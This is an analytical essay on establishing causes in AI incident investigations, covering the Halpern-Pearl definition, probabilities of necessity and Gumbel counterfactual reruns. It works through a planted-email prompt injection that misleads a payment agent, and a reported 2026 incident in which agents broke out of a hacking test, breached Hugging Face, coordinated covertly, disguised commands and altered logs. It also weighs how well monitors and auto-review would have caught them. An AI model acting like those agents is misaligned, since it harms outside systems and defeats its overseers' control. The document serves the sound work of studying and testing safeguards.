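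Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the main value of structured techniques is that they make reasoning transparent and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. But a written record helps a reviewer only if it shows how the analyst really decided, and in the UK trial, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Gustafson also says that using them reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which is a claim about accuracy and needs the same kind of evidence as any other.

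Feedback may matter more than the choice of technique. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecast accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in a four-year series of tournaments, and that practice also helped. The organisers could score every forecast because the events eventually happened or didn't. Investigators seldom find out whether their conclusions were right, so they can repeat the same error for years.

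A company could create incidents with known answers by planting faults in test copies of its systems. It might leave an outdated supplier record in one copy and put a malicious email in another, then give the logs to investigators randomly assigned to different methods. The logs would have much of the disorder of real records. The experiment would need many more people than the UK trial, because detecting an improvement from 35 to 50 per cent correct answers would take about 170 investigators in each group. Researchers could test the methods on AI analysts first, since these are much easier to obtain in such numbers, but a method that helps a language model may not help a person.

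Planted faults would still be simpler than many real ones because people usually plant them one at a time, whereas the loss in the payment example required both a wrong account number and a missing check. The person who plants a fault also knows what it is, so investigators who do well on planted faults have shown only that they can find a cause somebody has already thought of.

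## Whether investigators can say what would have happened otherwise

Suppose the company in the payment example has used every method well. Its argument map supports the planted-email hypothesis (H1), and Bayes' rule gives H1 a probability of 73 per cent. In replays, the agent paid the closed account 80 times in 100 with the email and 60 times in 100 without it. The insurer then asks whether the company would still have its £40,000 if nobody had sent the email.

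None of these results answers the insurer's question. The map shows that the evidence supports a claim. The 73 per cent is how confident the investigator should be that the agent followed the email. Even if it did, without the email it might still have copied the same number from the old supplier record. The replays measure an average effect over many runs, but the insurer is asking about a single run.

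Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns what tends to occur together, intervention concerns what tends to happen when someone makes a change, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case. Logs provide evidence of association, and replays provide evidence about interventions. An investigator has to add assumptions that neither logs nor replays can supply to reach a counterfactual.

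### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers use the same but-for test that Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis applies to each causal link. The test works well when every condition was needed, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, though almost everyone would call it the cause.

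For now, we assume that the agent in the payment example always behaves the same way in the same situation, and that either the email or the old record alone would have misled it. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the wrong payment, so both fail the but-for test, and by that test nothing caused the payment.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" in 2001 to deal with such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It requires a causal model, which consists of variables, an equation for each variable that depends on others, and the background facts of the case. A small model of the payment could be:

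- E = 1 if the planted email is in the agent's context
- R = 1 if the outdated record is in the database
- W = 1 if the agent pays the wrong account
- W = E or R

Under the 2015 definition, a condition X caused an outcome if it passes three tests:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X would have changed the outcome, while some set of other variables (possibly none) stays fixed at the values they actually had.
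3. No smaller part of X passes the other two tests. This prevents "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

The second test is the but-for test when nothing is held fixed, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause. In the small model, changing only the email (E) or only the record (R) makes no difference, whatever the investigator holds fixed, but changing both prevents the wrong payment. The email and the record together are therefore the cause, and each is "part of a cause". The 2001 and 2005 definitions would call each of them a cause, because they also allow the investigator to imagine that the record had been correct. Halpern sees an advantage in the newer wording because it distinguishes conditions that were each enough on their own from conditions that were all needed.

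More evidence can change the verdict. Suppose the payment command contains a misplaced space that appears only in the email. The investigator now knows where the number came from and can add two variables: "the agent copied the number from the email" and "the agent copied it from the record", which happens only if the agent hasn't already taken the number from the email. The second variable is false in the actual run. If the investigator holds it false and removes the email, the wrong payment doesn't happen. The email is now a cause by itself, and the record isn't part of any cause. The same reasoning identifies Suzy's throw as a cause, because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

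This result is sensible, but it doesn't help the insurer. The email produced the loss, though the company might have lost the money anyway. The definition is a test of what brought the loss about, which is a different question from whether the loss would have been avoided without the email. A report should make clear which question it addresses.

The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Suppose an analyst adds only a variable for "the record misled the agent in the absence of an email", and makes W true if there was an email or if this new variable is true. The numbers of wrong payments don't change, but the email is now the sole cause. The corresponding variable for the email would make the record the sole cause. Halpern shows the same thing with a forest fire and considers it desirable, because the choice of variables expresses what the analyst cares about. But in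 an investigation, the company's supplier and its email provider could each exploit this choice by commissioning a model in which the other is at fault, and the equations in both models would be right. The misplaced space is a good reason to add a variable because it is evidence about how the agent got the number, but a variable without such evidence shouldn't decide the finding.

### The disabled check again

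The disabled approval check raises a harder problem. It fails the but-for test because the reviewers had been approving everything. But in a model with a variable for "a reviewer approved this payment", that variable is false because no reviewer saw the payment, and holding it false makes the disabled check a cause of the loss.

But this means imagining that reviewers who approve everything would have declined to approve this payment. Halpern discusses a railway example with the same structure, in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model includes "the train went down the left-hand track", the flip counts as a cause of the train's arrival, which seems wrong. His remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as one where the train fails to take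 the left-hand track when the switch points that way. This remedy would probably remove the disabled check from the list of the payment's causes.

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already argued that a theory of causation needs a theory of what is normal as well as equations. He relates his approach to the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. The two approaches agree on all of Halpern and Pearl's original examples. Investigators still have to use judgement with either one. Whether it is normal for a manager to switch off a check, or for a reviewer to approve without reading, depends partly on what people in those jobs ought to do, so the question of what caused an incident is partly about responsibility and not purely factual.

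### How probable is it that the email was necessary?

The small model has a more basic defect. In the replays, the agent had both the email and the old record but still paid the right account 20 times in 100, so neither was strictly sufficient to cause the wrong payment. The investigator can give only a probability that the email was necessary.

Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that the factor and the outcome both occurred. For the payment:

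PN = P(no error without the email, given that the email was there and the error occurred)

In each of 100 situations like the one the agent faced, the agent would either make the error or not with the email, and likewise without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes. The replays give only the totals, which are 80 errors with the email and 60 without. Let c be the number of situations in which the email would prevent an error. The email must then produce an error in 20 + c situations, because the totals differ by 20. And c can't exceed 20, because the 80 situations that go wrong with the email and the c that go wrong only without it can't add up to more than 100. PN is therefore (20 + c) ÷ 80, which lies between 25 and 50 per cent.

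| What the agent would do | If c = 0 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the wrong account with or without the email | 60 | 40 |
| Pay the wrong account only with the email | 20 | 40 |
| Pay the wrong account only without the email | 0 | 20 |
| Pay the right account with or without the email | 20 | 0 |
| **Probability of necessity** | **20 ÷ 80 = 25%** | **40 ÷ 80 = 50%** |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general result. If p₁ is the error rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it, then:

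max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

They also prove that these limits can't be narrowed without more data or stronger assumptions. If we assume that the email never prevents an error (monotonicity), c is zero and PN is exactly 25 per cent. This assumption may be wrong even for a malicious email, because a suspicious message might lead the agent to check the account number with the supplier and discover that the record was out of date. Without evidence against this possibility, the investigator should report the range.

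American courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for legal responsibility. According to Tian and Pearl, this is a conservative version of "more probable than not", because a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) above 50 per cent if nothing else distorts the comparison. The relative risk here is 1.33 (0.8 ÷ 0.6), and even the top of the range for PN doesn't pass 50 per cent. At these rates, the company can show that the email made the mistake more likely, but not that the email was probably necessary for it.

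The calculation depends on several conditions:

- Nothing but the email differs systematically between the two groups of replays. An investigator who assigns the email at random can ensure this.
- The real run was like the replays. If the investigator has restored the wrong context, the range describes some other agent.
- The two error rates are exact. With 100 runs in each group they aren't: the lower limit could be anywhere from about 10 to 38 per cent, and the upper limit from about 39 to 65.

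### Narrowing the range

Details of the actual case can help a great deal. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower limits from background measurements. Suppose the database returns a supplier's old and new entries in random order, and the replays divide evenly as follows:

| Entry that came first | Errors with the email | Errors without the email | Probability of necessity |
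|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New | 60% | 20% | 67% to 100% |
| Both together | 80% | 60% | 25% to 37.5% |

The overall range has shrunk from 25 points to 12.5. More usefully, the database log may show which entry came first on the day. If the old entry came first, the email made no difference to the outcome, and if the new one did, the email was probably necessary. The average of 80 and 60 had combined these two different cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly uses what is known about the causal structure, even if the diagram is incomplete, to rule out some of the possibilities that keep the range wide.

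Records of ordinary use can also change the answer, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't get it. If those were the only data, the lower limit for PN would be 12.5 per cent. But when people choose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 users die, and 28 in 1,000 non-users. In a population split equally between the two, that makes 15 deaths per 1,000 people, of whom 14 were non-users. The trial indicates that 14 per 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users already account for all of these, so every user who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 100 per cent. (The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl admit.)

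The company's equivalent would be logs of everyday payments, some made with planted emails in the inbox and some without. If attackers prefer companies with messy records, for example, the logs will show a different pattern from the replays, and investigators could learn something from the two together that they couldn't learn from either alone.

### Repeating one run with the same random choices

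An investigator might hope to avoid probabilities by repeating the original run with the same random choices and only the email removed. A language model gives every possible next token a score. These scores determine each token's probability, and sampling software then uses random numbers to pick a token. If the provider saved those numbers, it seems that a single rerun should show what the model would have done without the email.

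The trouble is that software can turn the same probabilities into a choice in many ways. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can agree about the effects of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. To see how, suppose the payment comes down to one choice between two account numbers, and the software draws a random number between 0 and 1:

| How the software uses the draw | Errors with the email | Errors without the email | Probability of necessity |
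|---|---|---|---|
| It picks the closed account if the draw is below that account's probability | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| It makes a fresh draw for the rerun | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| It lists the accounts in order of appearance, and removing the email reverses the order | 80% | 60% | 50% |

With the reversed list, draws from 0 to 0.8 select the closed account when the email is there, and draws from 0.4 to 1 select it when the email isn't. Any draw below 0.4 therefore gives an error only with the email. Investigators couldn't tell the three mechanisms apart with any number of ordinary replays, because all three produce errors at the same rates.

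Ravfogel and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Tokens chosen this way follow the model's probabilities exactly. For the counterfactual, the analyst recalculates the scores without the email, adds the same random numbers and again picks the token with the highest total. If nobody saved the random numbers, the analyst can draw a set consistent with the text the model actually wrote.

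With two options, this method gives 25 per cent because it has a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. If a change raises the odds of the token the model picked relative to an alternative, the model won't switch to that alternative. Adding the email raises the odds of the closed account, so it can never turn an error into a correct payment. This is monotonicity again, at least for a single choice. The 25 per cent therefore comes from the assumption and isn't a finding about the agent.

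Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this. They defend Gumbel noise because it is simple and linked to an established model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, and they mention alternatives. That is a reasonable basis for research, but it would be a weak one for telling an insurer that the email made the difference.

A provider could do better by recording the random values its software actually used. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) produces alternative versions of students' writing by keeping the random values behind a text, changing the target score in the prompt and generating the text again, so that the new version stays close to the original. With a similar record of the payment run, investigators could establish what that particular software would have written without the email.

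Even that answer may be unreliable, because a run contains thousands of tokens, and once the rerun adds or drops a word, each later random number applies to a different part of the text. The agent might then pay the right account for reasons unrelated to the email's content. Investigators could check for this by deleting something harmless, such as a newsletter, and rerunning the agent with the same random numbers. If that changes the payment about as often as deleting the email does, the single-run result means very little. This is mostly not a problem if the company had turned random sampling off, because a faithful rerun without the email would then give the same answer every time.

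### Would OpenAI's safeguards have detected the attack?

The most prominent counterfactual claim in the 2026 investigations comes from OpenAI, whose technical report states that the safeguards it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The claim covers several safeguards, and OpenAI also says that a chain-of-thought monitor would have raised the alarm. It tested them in different ways:

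| Safeguard | What OpenAI ran afterwards | What the safeguard would have changed for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Evaluations of the classifiers, which it says would have flagged outputs from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark | The task itself, since the classifiers would have blocked the work |
| Production system prompt and agent software | A new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task | The agents' instructions from the start |
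| Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions | A set of transcripts from the incident | Everything after the first blocked action |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Retrospective evaluations on activity from the incident | Nothing until staff respond, if the agents don't know about it |

The classifiers are the least informative. ExploitGym asks models to exploit software flaws, so a working classifier should flag an agent that does exactly what the test requires. A flag therefore wouldn't show that an agent had escaped. OpenAI had turned the classifiers off so that they wouldn't interrupt the test. Had they been on, they might well have prevented the attack by stopping the test. METR thought they would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

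The new test of production instructions is an experiment on behaviour. OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure can fall to less than 1 per cent of their previous rate, though it calls these experiments preliminary. One passage of the technical report attributes the drop to the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An earlier passage refers to those of ChatGPT instead, as does *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested, which matters because it had deactivated the prototype that drove most of the attack.

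This is also an average effect, and the attack depended on agents that built on one another's work. If the hundredfold drop had applied to joining the attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700, and they might never have found one another. But METR traced both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first successful way into the company's servers to a single agent. Investigators can't tell which of these would have mattered more from a test that runs agents separately.

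Auto-review comes closer to the actual events because OpenAI applied it to real transcripts. According to the technical report, it would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one agent's run). OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it used, how it chose them or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions. The transcripts can show only where auto-review would first have intervened. An agent whose action fails will try something else, and these agents were exceptionally persistent. Some of the later actions in the transcript would therefore never have occurred, and actions that no transcript contains would have replaced them.

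The strongest counterfactual claim is the one about the monitor. A monitor that only reads can't affect an agent that doesn't know about it, so the recorded run shows what would have happened with the monitor in place, up to the point where somebody responded to the first alert. OpenAI says the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Investigators can test such a claim from records alone. The test is easier because the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, according to METR, though they did try to disguise their commands.

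This claim still warrants caution. It concerns the monitoring system that OpenAI had deployed by late August. OpenAI also had monitors before the incident, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI used what it learned while investigating to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same events it had used to improve it, and the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch something new. False alarms matter too. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged just one in 200 would produce 100 false alarms, and a reviewer might mistake the real alarm for another false one.

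The state of the logs is also unclear. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered entries in its transcripts. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different copy from METR's. An investigator would need to know which copy OpenAI used in its retrospective tests.

Finally, an alert has to lead somebody to act, and the one on 27 June hadn't stopped the test. Under a rule introduced since, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule in place, a page in July would probably have stopped the attack. But this assumes both a new monitor and a new rule, and the company had neither in July.

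It is plausible that the monitor would have detected the incident, but the claim that the incident would have been prevented remains largely untested. OpenAI could test it by running groups of agents against a copy of its old systems and an imitation of Hugging Face, choosing at random which groups have the safeguards. Staff who didn't know which alerts were real would have to decide whether to stop each run. Using the original prototype would make the test most convincing, but also most dangerous.

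### Testing causes in training

Replays start with a finished model, so they can't show why training made the model behave this way. OpenAI's evidence on this is the rise in rule-breaking during training, which could have other explanations. A model that gets better at hacking will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them, and tasks with broken tools may have been more common late in training.

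The direct test is an ablation, which means training the model again with one suspected ingredient removed. OpenAI's account suggests at least three candidates:

- Training rewarded some agents that had cheated or broken out of their task.
- OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes that the habit spread to situations without the tool.
- The prototype's training overlapped with the period when agents had an unofficial message board and unintended internet access, so it could have learned from using them.

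To test whether rewarded cheating contributed to the trend, OpenAI could return to a checkpoint from before the trend began and train two versions of the model. One would leave out the episodes in which cheating earned a reward. The other would leave out the same number of ordinary episodes of similar difficulty, to control for the effect of less training. OpenAI would then give both versions the same hacking test in a sealed environment.

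The relevant sample size is the number of training runs. Seven hundred agents that share one set of weights are a single result of training, however many transcripts they produce. Two training runs with identical data can also differ by chance, so each version needs several repetitions. The three candidates may interact, as the email and the old record did, and testing every combination takes eight versions. Three repetitions of each would require 24 training runs. If each run used a tenth of the computing power used to train the prototype, the experiment would use 2.4 times as much as the prototype's training did.

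Few companies would spend that on an explanation, and an outside investigator couldn't. Smaller models are much cheaper but may never become capable enough to show the behaviour. Another cheap option is to edit the finished model, for instance by suppressing whatever internal pattern seems to represent cheating. This tests whether the pattern influences behaviour now, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from. The edit may also change more than intended. Ravfogel and colleagues kept the sampling noise fixed while they applied several common editing techniques to language models, and found that even narrowly targeted edits altered unrelated text.

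As a practical compromise, investigators could test only the factor they most suspect, with a few repeated training runs from a late checkpoint. OpenAI has said it is running smaller-scale training to assess its models' behaviour before it resumes its largest planned run. Adding a run without the rewarded cheating would take comparatively few extra resources, provided the company has kept the earlier checkpoints and a record of which episodes earned a reward.
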